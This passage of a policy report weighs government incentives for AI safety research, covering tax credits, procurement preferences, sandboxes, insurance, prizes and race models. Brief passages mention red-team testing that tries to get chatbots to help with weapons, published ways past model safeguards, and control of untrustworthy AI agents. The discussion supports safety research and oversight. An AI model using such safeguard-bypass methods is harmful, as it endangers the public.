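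The 2025 draft partly dealt with this by adding tax surcharges for preventable harm, which the rival would have to pay too. Narotzki notes that companies might respond by lobbying for weaker standards or moving to countries with laxer rules. The relocation risk applies mainly to the surcharges, since a company gains nothing by leaving a country that only offers it a credit. Narotzki also doubts that tax officials have the expertise to judge claims about AI safety.

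### Developers with no tax to pay

The US research credit is not refundable, so a company that owes no tax gets nothing that year. The Congressional Research Service's *The General Business Credit* (2026) explains that companies can apply an unused credit to the previous year's tax or save it for up to 20 years. A large company can use credits to cover only roughly three quarters of its tax bill each year. Matrix would owe $210 million on its $1 billion of income and could use about $157 million of business credits, so a $10 million safety credit would be well under the limit.

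OpenAI is in a very different position. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company told investors its operating loss exceeded $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter. An operating loss is not the same as a tax loss, but a company losing this much is unlikely to owe significant income tax. OpenAI also lost $20.92 billion in 2025, so it probably has no tax from the previous year to recover.

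OpenAI could save the credit until it became profitable, but the delay would reduce its value. At a 10 percent interest rate, a $10 million credit used in five years would be worth about $6.2 million today, so a 25 percent credit would in effect be about 15.5 percent. The wait might be longer, because companies can use past losses to reduce their taxable profits. A possible tax saving in the 2030s will not help a safety team get the chips it needs this quarter.

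Young companies can get around this. A business with less than $5 million in annual sales can use up to $500,000 a year of its research credit against payroll tax, for at most five years. This could help a small interpretability start-up but not OpenAI, whose sales are thousands of times over the limit. The small-business rules in the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* also exclude tax-exempt organisations, such as nonprofit alignment groups.

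Haykel suggests making the safety credit refundable or transferable for developers that operate at a loss. Congress has already done both for some clean energy credits. Tax-exempt organisations, states and a few other bodies can receive those credits as cash, while ordinary companies can sell them to someone who owes tax. If OpenAI sold a $10 million safety credit for $9 million, it would get the money immediately and the buyer would gain $1 million. A refund would give OpenAI the full $10 million at the same cost to the treasury.

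A refundable credit would work much like a grant that the company awards itself and the tax office checks afterwards. Accurate classification would matter more than with a non-refundable credit, because an unprofitable company that wrongly claimed a refund would get the cash at once, whereas a non-refundable credit would cost the government nothing until the company made a profit.

### Would it change a research director's decision?

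Even a generous credit is small compared with what developers spend. The $10 million in the Matrix example is about 0.05 percent of OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025. A company that expects enormous profits from leading the race to more capable AI may not care about even a few hundred million dollars.

Arbel replies that the credit only has to influence where the next dollar goes. He is right that the rate matters more than the total, because a 25 percent discount on safety research applies to each additional project, however large the rest of the budget.

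A tax credit changes a company's choice between projects only if they are close enough in value. Suppose a research director has $10 million of computing power to allocate. A capability project would be worth $12 million to the company and a safety project $10 million, so the director would choose the capability project. A 25 percent credit on the $10 million would add $2.5 million to the value of the safety project, which is enough to reverse the decision. If the capability project were worth $15 million, the director would still choose it.

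A project that brings forward a major release could easily be worth several times its cost, so developers will choose it over safety research with or without the credit. The credit is more likely to affect modest projects, such as a small improvement in a model's writing, which developers might give up for safety research if that research cost slightly less.

Gan's model of the race between labs gives some support to Arbel. A lab that cut capability research from 50 to 45 percent of its computing power, while its rivals did not, was only about 0.1 percent worse off. If it expected to earn $100 billion, about $100 million would be enough for it to accept the cut.

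A tax credit works only for small changes, because larger ones cost disproportionately more. It might persuade a developer to expand its safety research somewhat, but it would not get the developer to stop competing.

The chip shortage is another problem for Arbel's argument. A credit pays part of the price of a chip, but a developer that cannot get enough chips has to take any it uses for safety away from other work. The value of that lost work may be much larger than the price of the chip. The tax saving may also never reach the safety team, because the company receives it through its tax return and managers can spend it on anything. Congress could require developers to add the credit to their safety budgets, but a company could then cut its own contribution by the same amount.

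For the same reason, a credit on existing safety research could speed up capability research. If Matrix receives $10 million for work it had already planned, it can spend the money on training a larger model. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources brings advanced AI sooner. A credit on increases in the safety share avoids most of this windfall. If it worked, it would slow capability research slightly, by about 11 days in the earlier example of doubling safety's share.

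### What earlier research credits achieved

Economists measure the effect of a research credit by how much spending rises when research becomes cheaper. Older studies found that a 1 percent fall in cost led to about 1 percent more research, according to the Congressional Research Service. Recent estimates of the increase range from 2 to 4 percent. On this basis, the Service calculates that the US credit raises research spending by between 8.6 and 34.3 percent.

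The same method gives a rough estimate of what a safety credit might do. Suppose developers spend $100 million on safety and receive a refundable 25 percent credit on all of it, which lowers their cost by 25 percent. The table also includes a low response of 0.2 for a developer that hardly reacts to price.

| Extra research for each 1% fall in cost | Safety research with the credit | Cost to the treasury | Cost per additional dollar of research |
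|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $105 million | $26.25 million | $5.25 |
| 1% | $125 million | $31.25 million | $1.25 |
| 2% | $150 million | $37.5 million | $0.75 |
| 4% | $200 million | $50 million | $0.50 |

A credit is good value in the last two rows and poor value in the first, but nobody has measured which row describes frontier developers. The calculation is also less reliable for a 25 percent price cut than for a small one, and it assumes that companies report their spending honestly.

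Some of the best evidence that research credits produce real innovation comes from Britain. In 2008, the UK raised the limit on company assets for its more generous research tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2023) compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. Those below did more research and obtained more patents, and the effect lasted for up to seven years. Other companies working on similar technologies also patented more.

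The patents matter because a company that merely relabelled existing spending as research would have nothing new to patent. But the companies were fairly small, and many probably could not borrow enough for the research they wanted to do. A frontier developer that can raise billions from investors is likely to respond less to a tax credit. The result applies better to interpretability start-ups and independent testing companies.

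Arbel's main precedent is the US tax credit for rare-disease drugs, which Congress created in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. The credit originally covered half the cost of clinical trials, but Congress cut it to a quarter from 2018. Arbel points out that regulators have approved hundreds of these drugs since the act. However, the act also gave each approved drug seven years without direct competition, so the number of approvals does not measure the effect of the tax credit alone.

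In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Yin (2008) found that the Orphan Drug Act led to a lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common rare diseases, but only a temporary increase for the rarest ones. A tax credit lowers the cost of developing a drug, but the company still needs enough patients to buy it.

A tax credit may do little for the safety research that most needs a subsidy. It could persuade developers to do more reliability research, which customers pay for, but research on preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon brings in very little revenue, much like a drug for a few hundred patients. A 25 percent credit would leave the developer paying most of the cost of that research. Grants can cover the whole cost, so they are a better choice for this work.

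The orphan drug credit also shows how companies adapt to a definition. A disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A company can meet that limit by developing a drug for a small group of patients with a common disease, such as those with a particular mutation. *R&D Policy, Agency Costs and Innovation in Personalized Medicine* (Yin, 2009) found that companies developed drugs for such subgroups in response to the Orphan Drug Act. Some of these drugs are valuable because they suit those patients better, but companies may have developed others mainly to qualify for the credit.

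An AI developer could similarly split a large capability project and present the part that reduces errors as a separate safety project. Drug companies at least have to ask the Food and Drug Administration to recognise a drug as an orphan drug before they can claim the credit. A safety credit could also require advance approval, which would be manageable with so few developers. But officials would find it harder than the drug regulator does to decide what qualifies, because they would have no equivalent of a patient count.

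## What can governments offer besides money?

Governments can also reward safety research in ways that don't appear in a budget, such as extra time without competitors or an advantage in public purchasing, though somebody still pays for most of these rewards. The closest precedent is an American scheme for testing medicines on children. Congress first offered companies a reward for the research, then passed a second law that made some of it compulsory.

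### Six more months without competitors

Drug companies used to test most medicines only on adults, so doctors often had little evidence about the right dose for a child. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encouraged companies to study children too, but few new studies followed. Congress added a reward in 1997. If a company completes the particular studies the FDA asks for, makers of cheaper generic copies have to wait another six months to compete. The company earns the six months even if the studies show that the drug does not work in children.

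Since 2003 the FDA has also been able to order studies of certain new drugs without offering a reward. The FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) counts 1,313 drug label changes between 1998 and 2024 that added information about children.

| | Reward | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What the company gets | Six more months without generics | Nothing |
| What the studies can cover | Any use that may help children, including rare diseases | Only the use approved for adults, with most rare-disease drugs exempt |
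| Label changes from this law alone | 261 (20%) | 838 (64%) |

Another 132 changes came from both laws together. Dionna Green, who runs the FDA's paediatric office, said at the FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025) that the power to require studies drives this research much more than the reward does. Her count supports that, but it treats a corrected dose the same as a new treatment. Companies can also earn the reward for studies that the FDA has no power to require.

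Pediatric exclusivity has been an expensive reward. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) examined nine drugs. The trials cost a median of $12.3 million per drug, and the companies' median gain, after tax and trial costs, was $134.3 million. One company lost $8.9 million, and another gained $507.9 million.

Five of the nine drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 22 percent of all the drugs studied under the programme at the time, so the median gain is too high for a typical drug. The method makes it possible to estimate a more typical figure. Li and colleagues took half a year's sales, subtracted 10 percent for discounts, assumed that half of the rest was profit before fixed costs, and subtracted 30 percent for tax:

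gain before study costs = annual sales × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7.

A drug with $1 billion in annual sales would gain about $158 million. A drug with the programme's median sales of $181 million would gain about $29 million, against a median study cost of about $10 million after tax. The $29 million estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that generics would otherwise have taken all of the drug's sales. If they would have taken only 55 percent, the gain falls to about $16 million.

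*Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) applied that 55 percent assumption to four cancer drugs. The companies spent $156 million on the trials and earned $1,237 million in revenue from the extra months. Ruxolitinib alone earned $741 million, although its trials did not lead to approval for children. Patients and insurers paid for this because cheaper generics arrived later.

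The size of the reward depends on how much adults spend on the drug, which has little to do with how much children need the research. The reward also gives companies little reason to hurry, because the extra months come at the end of a drug's protected life. The FDA granted the reward for those four cancer drugs 11 to 13 years after first approving them.

Cutting the reward to three months would have reduced the median gain in Li and colleagues' sample to $64 million without fixing the mismatch. Researchers who studied the programme's costs suggested that the government instead pay a fixed award for each completed study or fund the studies directly, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Sutter (2025), in *US FDA Plan To Limit Studies Eligible For Pediatric Exclusivity Criticized*, reported that industry opposed an FDA plan to narrow which studies earn the six-month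 reward.

The requirement is cheaper for the public, but companies often miss its deadlines. In *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025) followed 222 required studies that were due by the end of 2024. Companies completed 24 percent by the original deadline and 55 percent by the end of the period. New approvals for children took an average of 5.7 years to appear on labels, while findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took 8.3 years.

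Many of these studies take place after the drug is on sale for adults. This avoids delaying the launch, but it leaves the FDA with little leverage over a company that falls behind. Congress has since authorised enforcement against companies that miss their obligations without making a diligent effort to meet them, according to MichBio's *Give Kids a Chance*.

AI companies have no equivalent of the date when generics arrive, so governments could not copy the reward directly. The nearest proposal is Arbel's plan for patents on safety techniques, which inventors would have to license to everyone on fair terms for a modest royalty. This would pay companies for sharing their work, but developers keep much of their training secret, so an inventor would struggle to prove that a rival was using the technique. A reward that arrives a decade later, as it did for the cancer drugs, would also be useless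 for models that companies replace within months.

### An advantage in public purchasing

Arbel's "AI Safety Charter" would give companies with strong safety records priority when agencies buy AI, along with simpler regulatory paperwork. Suppose three equally good developers compete for a contract that would earn the winner $60 million in profit. Each has a one in three chance of winning, so its expected profit is $20 million. If a safety preference raises one company's chance to one in two, its expected profit rises to $30 million, so it should be willing to spend up to $10 million to qualify.

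If all three companies qualify for the preference, none has an advantage over the others, but any that gave up its safety record would be at a disadvantage. The preference would then work much like a requirement for selling to the government, at little cost to the treasury. The incentive is still small for a company as large as OpenAI. It would matter more to a smaller developer that relies on public contracts.

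Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence. It shows that government orders can attract companies, but those were huge orders for new products. We can infer little from them about whether an advantage over other bidders would change what an AI company researches. Agencies would also need a way to rank models by safety, a problem shared by the Federation of American Scientists' plan for buying interpretable systems.

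A government can also use its purchasing power against a company that restricts how customers use its models. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A developer would have good reason to doubt a promise of preferential treatment unless Congress wrote the criteria into law.

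### Supervised testing

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product on a limited number of customers while a regulator supervises the trial and explains the rules. Britain's financial regulator announced the first one in 2015. By July 2019, 375 firms had applied and the regulator had accepted 118.

In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied firms that entered a regulatory sandbox in five groups over about two and a half years, which let them compare firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. Over the two years after entry, firms raised 15 percent more capital, or about $700,000, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 percent.

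All these firms eventually entered the sandbox, so the comparison avoids the most obvious problem, that the regulator picked promising firms. But a firm may have waited for its place before approaching investors, which would exaggerate the effect. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that entry was not random.

The details suggest at least part of the effect is real. The sandbox helped small, young firms most, and especially helped firms attract foreign and first-time investors, who knew least about them. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, probably because they needed less help with the rules.

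Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive, at 75 percent compared with 60 percent for similar firms that never entered. This is weaker evidence, because the regulator had selected the sandbox firms for offering genuine innovations.

The British study is good evidence that supervision can make it easier for new firms to raise money. But it did not measure whether customers were safer, or whether firms did more safety research.

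The EU's AI sandboxes are far behind. The AI Act originally gave every member state until August 2026 to set one up, as the law firm CMS explains. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), only Spain had one running a year before that deadline, and 16 countries had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox admitted 12 AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, and the experience helped the Spanish authority write guidelines for other companies.

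In 2026 the EU moved the deadline to August 2027 and created an EU-wide sandbox that gives smaller companies priority. Many national governments were not ready to oversee the AI Act. The news site Forkast reports that in June only nine of the 27 had fully designated the authorities responsible for it.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that companies in a regulatory sandbox get too little in return for close supervision. A company that acts in good faith and follows the agreed plan avoids fines, but it is still liable for any harm it causes and gets no tax relief. Sandboxes are most attractive when the rules outside them are strict and about to take effect. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so companies have less reason to seek help with those duties now.

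### Permission to look for faults

Some researchers would test AI models without extra reward if companies let them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent safety research. Someone who tried to get a chatbot to help with a weapon so they could report the weakness could lose their account or face legal action under computer-misuse law. Researchers who look for ordinary software security flaws already have more protection. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection.

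A safe harbour is a legal promise that people who follow certain rules will not be punished. Klyman and colleagues want Congress to extend a proposed safe harbour for social media research to cover research on generative AI. They also want the Defense Department's bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws, to cover unsafe behaviour by AI models. Unlike the bounties, the legal protection would cost the public almost nothing, though AI companies would have to pay staff to read the reports.

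Attackers could pose as researchers to claim the protection. Klyman and colleagues reply that it would cover only research done under strict rules, and that testing creates no additional safety risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. The second claim is too strong, because a published method for getting past a model's safeguards could help people who would never have found it themselves. The law could reduce this risk by requiring researchers to report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it.

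No one knows how much research the threat of a ban prevents. Klyman and colleagues note that people with connections to the companies do much of the existing work, while thousands of others may not want to risk a ban. A safe harbour would help those who already have a salary and enough computing power. Some companies support the idea, but several have indicated they will not change their policies unless the government makes them.

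Legal protection can also reward developers. Arbel hopes that good safety practices will spread until courts treat them as the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases. Companies that followed them would then find it easier to defend themselves against lawsuits than companies that ignored them. But developers might do only what the standard lists and stop looking for dangers it leaves out. If following the standard gave complete immunity, a company would have little financial reason to fix a new problem before regulators updated the standard.

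### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal government did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses cases like these to argue that insurers could also make frontier AI safer. Cristian Trout, who wrote it, works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, although the company did not fund the research.

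Insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They were already safer than other drivers, and they became 30 percent safer once the monitoring started.

An insurer will pay for research if it expects the research to reduce claims by more than it costs. Suppose a better test for dangerous behaviour would cost $10 million to develop and save insurers a total of $30 million in claims. If five insurers share the market equally and all can use the test, the one that pays for it saves only $6 million, so none of them will fund it. A single insurer covering the whole industry would save the full $30 million, so it should fund the test.

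Trout therefore wants governments to require frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. He thinks this would increase funding for tests of dangerous capabilities, for methods of controlling untrustworthy AI agents, and possibly for interpretability.

He does not expect insurers to fund speculative research into new ways of building AI, because it would not reduce the claims they expect to pay on the models they already cover. Yet some researchers think that today's methods will fail on much more capable systems, and that developers will need designs with mathematical guarantees of safety. If they are right, grants would still have to pay for some of the most important work.

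The US nuclear industry is Trout's main precedent. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, plant operators created a body to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a jointly owned insurer that covers only members of that body and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation.

But the operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before the accident, so insurance alone was not enough. It is hard to credit the new insurer with the later improvement, because the government could also take away a plant's licence.

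Insurance can also fail because an insurer saves money when a customer avoids paying damages, whether or not the customer prevented any harm. Trout cites research finding that insurers that cover hacking hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Clear, strict liability rules would make this less profitable.

Governments could make insurance cheaper by promising to cover the largest losses. Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. With a public guarantee above that limit, taxpayers would carry the risk of the worst catastrophes, which developers already have too little reason to prevent. Charging developers for the guarantee, with lower prices for safer ones, would preserve some of the incentive to prevent catastrophes. The price would be hard to set because insurers have very little experience of serious AI accidents.

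### Medals and public recognition

Arbel argues that companies will also compete for honour. He proposes a medal for AI safety research, presented at a White House ceremony, whose winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He also proposes a public leaderboard showing which organisation was first to solve each recognised safety problem.

One of Arbel's two main examples is the US workplace-safety agency's Voluntary Protection Programs. Workplaces that meet the standards can fly a special flag and appear on the agency's website. Arbel says participants' injury rates are about 50 percent below the industry average, and he treats this as evidence that recognition works.

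Participants' below-average injury rate is weak evidence that the programme prevents injuries, because workplaces must meet the standards before joining. Suppose an industry has ten equally large workplaces. Five have two injuries a year for every 100 workers and five have six, so the average is four. If only the five safer ones join, participants' injury rate will be 50 percent below average even if the programme prevents no injuries. A fairer test would follow the same workplaces before and after they joined, and compare them with similar ones that wanted to join but had not yet joined.

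Arbel's other example is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which has honoured well-run American organisations since 1987 and carries no cash prize. An analysis commissioned by NIST estimated its benefits at 820 times its costs. Arbel says most of the gains came from improvements companies made while trying to win.

Companies that apply for a quality award probably want to improve anyway, so some of those gains would have happened without it. But even if that were true of 99 percent of the benefits, and the costs stayed the same, the ratio of benefits to costs would still be about 8 to 1.

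A more serious problem is that the award encourages something already profitable, since a factory that makes fewer faulty products wastes less and keeps more customers. Research that protects strangers from a misused AI model earns the developer much less.

Arbel's seat belt story has the same weakness. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959 and let other carmakers copy it, which helped make Volvo one of the best-known car brands in the world. But seat belts protect the person who buys the car. Even with that benefit to buyers, Ford gained no advantage over its rivals when it offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956.

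Recognition seems to work best when customers notice it and care about what it rewards. The Royal Agricultural Society's medals, which winners could advertise to farmers, seem to have led to more patents, but the European companies that received an official mark of quality without a grant did no better afterwards.

Arbel also claims that companies cannot easily game prestige. That may be true of a medal awarded by experts who have studied the research, but a leaderboard is reliable only if its tests measure safety. If it used a benchmark that mostly tracks capability, such as TruthfulQA, the company with the strongest model could win a safety honour without doing any extra safety research.

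## Do rewards slow development less than penalties?

Formal models give some support to the idea that rewards slow AI development less than penalties, but the result depends heavily on the form of the reward and on whether an accident would hurt anyone besides the developer that caused it.

### Safe and unsafe play

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize, such as control of a new market. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs money and moves the developer forward at speed 1, while playing unsafe costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they tie. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

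Developers in the model tend to copy whoever earns more per round, and Han and colleagues calculate which behaviour spreads. Suppose s is 1.5 and winning at the safe speed earns 100 a round. An unsafe winner finishes sooner, so it earns 150 a round if it avoids disaster. The table shows average earnings, leaving out small costs and sales along the way. A safe developer with an unsafe rival earns nothing.

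| Risk of disaster | Both play safe | Both play unsafe | Unsafe developer with a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 |
| 50% | 50 each | 37.5 each | 75 |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 |

At a 20 percent risk, both developers do better by playing unsafe, which is also the best outcome for society in the model. At 50 percent, they would do better if both played safe, but each can raise its earnings from 50 to 75 by switching to unsafe play, so unsafe play spreads. At 90 percent, switching to unsafe play would cut a developer's earnings from 50 to 15, so safe play spreads without any incentive.

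Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play spreads by itself if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Individual and social interests conflict only between these two values, so an incentive for safety could help in that range.

### Slowing a rival or helping one

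The incentives in this model come from the developers. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research. This slows the rival, but it also slows the punisher somewhat. A safe developer can instead reward a safe rival by lending it staff or knowledge, which speeds up the rival but slows the giver.

Punishment can work even if it slows both sides equally. If each side loses 0.75 in speed, half the unsafe speed, developers that punish gain ground against unsafe ones at any risk above about 67 percent, instead of 78 percent. If punishment stops both sides completely, the threshold falls to 33 percent, so punishment works throughout the conflict zone.

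Punishment becomes a problem when it slows the punisher only a little and the rival a lot. Suppose it cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the unsafe rival's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Unsafe play can then die out even at a 20 percent risk, where two unsafe developers would have finished in two thirds of the time and earned 60 each, compared with 50 each for two safe ones. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

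In the model, rewards do not cause over-regulation, and they can make safe developers faster than unsafe ones. In one example, giving help lowers a developer's speed by 1.5 and raises its rival's by 3. Two safe developers that help each other therefore each move at a speed of 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, while an unsafe developer moves at 1.5.

Developers that give rewards stay rare, because a safe rival can accept help and give none. In the conflict zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only if they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient by much more. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. For technologies already known to be risky, such as new aircraft, they think penalties may work better.

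### If the reward is cash

This case for rewards assumes that they speed up development. Prizes, grants and tax credits provide money, which doesn't shorten safety tests.

If a government pays developers 40 a round for playing safe when the risk is 50 percent, a developer with a safe rival earns 90 by playing safe and 75 by playing unsafe. With an unsafe rival, those payoffs are 40 and 37.5. Both developers therefore play safe, at speed 1. A fine of 40 a round for unsafe play would lead to the same choices and speed, and would differ only in who pays.

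Cash rewards can over-regulate as well. At a 20 percent risk, any payment above 70 makes safe play more profitable whatever the rival does. If a government didn't know the risk and paid 75 to be certain, it would slow developers down even though, in this model, speed is better for everyone at that risk. A developer could also spend the money on more chips to speed up, but then the government would be paying for capability research.

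### Penalties only for broken promises

In a follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a penalty that a government could use without knowing the risk. Two developers can agree to play safe, and only a developer that signs and then breaks the agreement faces a penalty. Developers that want an agreement play unsafe if their rival refuses to sign, so refusing doesn't bring an easy win.

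The earlier numbers show why this works. At a 50 percent risk, two developers earn 50 each with an agreement and 37.5 without one, so both have reason to sign. At a 20 percent risk, they earn 50 with an agreement and 60 without one, so they stay out and move faster. In the simulations, voluntary agreements avoided over-regulation at low risk and reduced unsafe play in the conflict zone, whether rivals or an outside institution imposed the penalties.

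A voluntary agreement needs an effective penalty, because without one a developer could sign, play unsafe against a rival that complied, and earn 75. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research and the White House Accord both lacked penalties. Voluntary agreements also do little to protect outsiders, since two developers that face little danger themselves have no reason to sign one.

### Paying inspectors

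A penalty deters developers only if someone is likely to catch them breaking the rules. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to a market in which governments set safety targets and developers must hire private inspectors to check compliance. The inspectors can invest in good tests, or they can save the money and fail to detect any violations.

In the main example, good tests cost an inspector 1 per developer and catch 60 percent of unsafe developers. The government pays inspectors 1.2. Developers can see how good an inspector is, and many learn to play safe only when the inspector is good.

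If the government pays inspectors only for catching unsafe developers, a good inspector that deters unsafe behaviour earns nothing and loses the 1 it spent on tests, while a careless inspector loses nothing. Inspectors therefore stop investing in tests, and unsafe behaviour returns. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every inspector and taking the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a good inspector whose clients behave safely then keeps 0.2 after paying for tests, while a careless one loses its payment and earns nothing.

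Anyone who commits to buying safety audits should not pay only for the faults that auditors find. But the government still needs people who can find faults that inspectors miss.

Bova and colleagues also find that private inspectors over-regulate less than a government agency does. When good tests don't deter unsafe development, the inspectors lose money on them and mostly stop running them. In the model, faster development is often better for society in these cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the agency, because the model makes it test equally hard whatever the risk, while a real agency could inspect low-risk systems less.

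### Cheaper computing

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a subsidy that makes computing power cheaper, which developers can use for safety or for speed. The change OpenAI wants in the US research credit would be a subsidy of this kind.

Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. A disaster costs every developer the prize and may impose further losses on them. Performance and safety depend on computing power as follows:

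performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. "Safety" means the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

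If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More computing therefore makes it safer only if θ is below α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose how to divide their computing. Lowering the price of computing for all of them raises safety if θ is below the threshold and reduces it if θ is above.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1. A developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster gets four times as much computing and divides it in the same proportions as before. If θ is 0.5, its chance rises to about 93 percent. If θ is 1.5, its chance falls to about 86 percent, and a tax on computing would make AI safer than a subsidy would. Researchers have studied how safety improves with computing far less than how performance does, so a government would struggle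 to tell which case applied.

If a subsidy for a single developer is large enough, rivals cannot compete, and the developer can spend its cheap computing on safety. In the model, the chance of avoiding disaster then approaches 100 percent. This result assumes that developers care only about winning, and it may not hold if they also want better AI sooner for its own sake. The model also leaves out the danger of giving one company that much power.

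Smaller subsidies can backfire. Suppose one developer is slightly more careful than its rival, meaning it believes safety is harder to achieve. If the more careful developer gets cheaper chips, its rival may put less effort into safety to keep up, and the more careful developer may not be able to offset the added risk. Subsidizing a much more careful developer does more good than subsidizing its rival, but this is reliable only if no developer except the winner can cause a disaster.

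The advice can reverse if a "careful" developer is one that expects a disaster to do more harm. Subsidising the less careful developer is then often better, because the subsidy gives it a lead and reduces the pressure on it to cut corners, while its careful rival gives up less safety to catch up.

Jensen and colleagues observed these patterns in many examples solved by computer but did not prove that they always hold. Their subsidies also come without conditions. They suggest that future work examine discounts for developers that commit to a certain level of safety, which would be closer to the safety incentives governments are considering.

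### Fines and subsidies for everyday errors

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) covers ordinary failures rather than catastrophes. In its example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Several competing agencies use a model from the same AI provider, and both the agencies and the provider can pay for additional safety training.

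A simple version of Tsoy's formula lets us compare fines and subsidies directly. Suppose errors cost an agency $100,000 divided by the number of units of safety training it buys, and each unit costs $1,000. The agency minimises its total cost by buying ten units, spending $10,000 on training and losing $10,000 to errors.

| Policy | Training bought | Total cost to the agency | Government budget |
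|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 units | $20,000 | No change |
| Fines that double the cost of errors | 14 units | $28,000 | Gains $7,000 |
| A subsidy for half the cost of training | 14 units | $14,000 | Loses $7,000 |

The fine and the subsidy produce the same amount of safety. The fine makes using AI less profitable, so it might slow adoption, whereas the subsidy makes using AI more profitable at public expense. This is the clearest support among these models for the idea that rewards slow innovation less, but it concerns how quickly businesses adopt AI, not how quickly more capable AI systems arrive.

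Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little. Suppose a safer model would be worth $1 million to each of ten agencies, and the provider can bargain for half of that in higher fees. It would earn $5 million, so it would not make the improvement if it cost $6 million, even though the improvement would be worth $10 million to its customers. A subsidy to the provider could solve this problem, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

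The model assumes perfect enforcement and that the business using the AI bears the losses from the AI's errors. It therefore provides little evidence about an AI system that helps someone attack strangers, where the business has much less to lose.

### Rewarding safety warnings

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious security flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders fix the flaws, but it also showed competitors how capable the model was. Ding (2026) studies this side effect in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

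Public records don't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. But Ding points out that OpenAI said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In the model, a lab has proof that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. In Ding's example, a warning lets defenders reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that responds by speeding up its research raises the chance by 4 points. The rival speeds up when it thinks the lab is ahead. Advanced labs have the most to lose from a rival speeding up, so they are more likely to stay silent.

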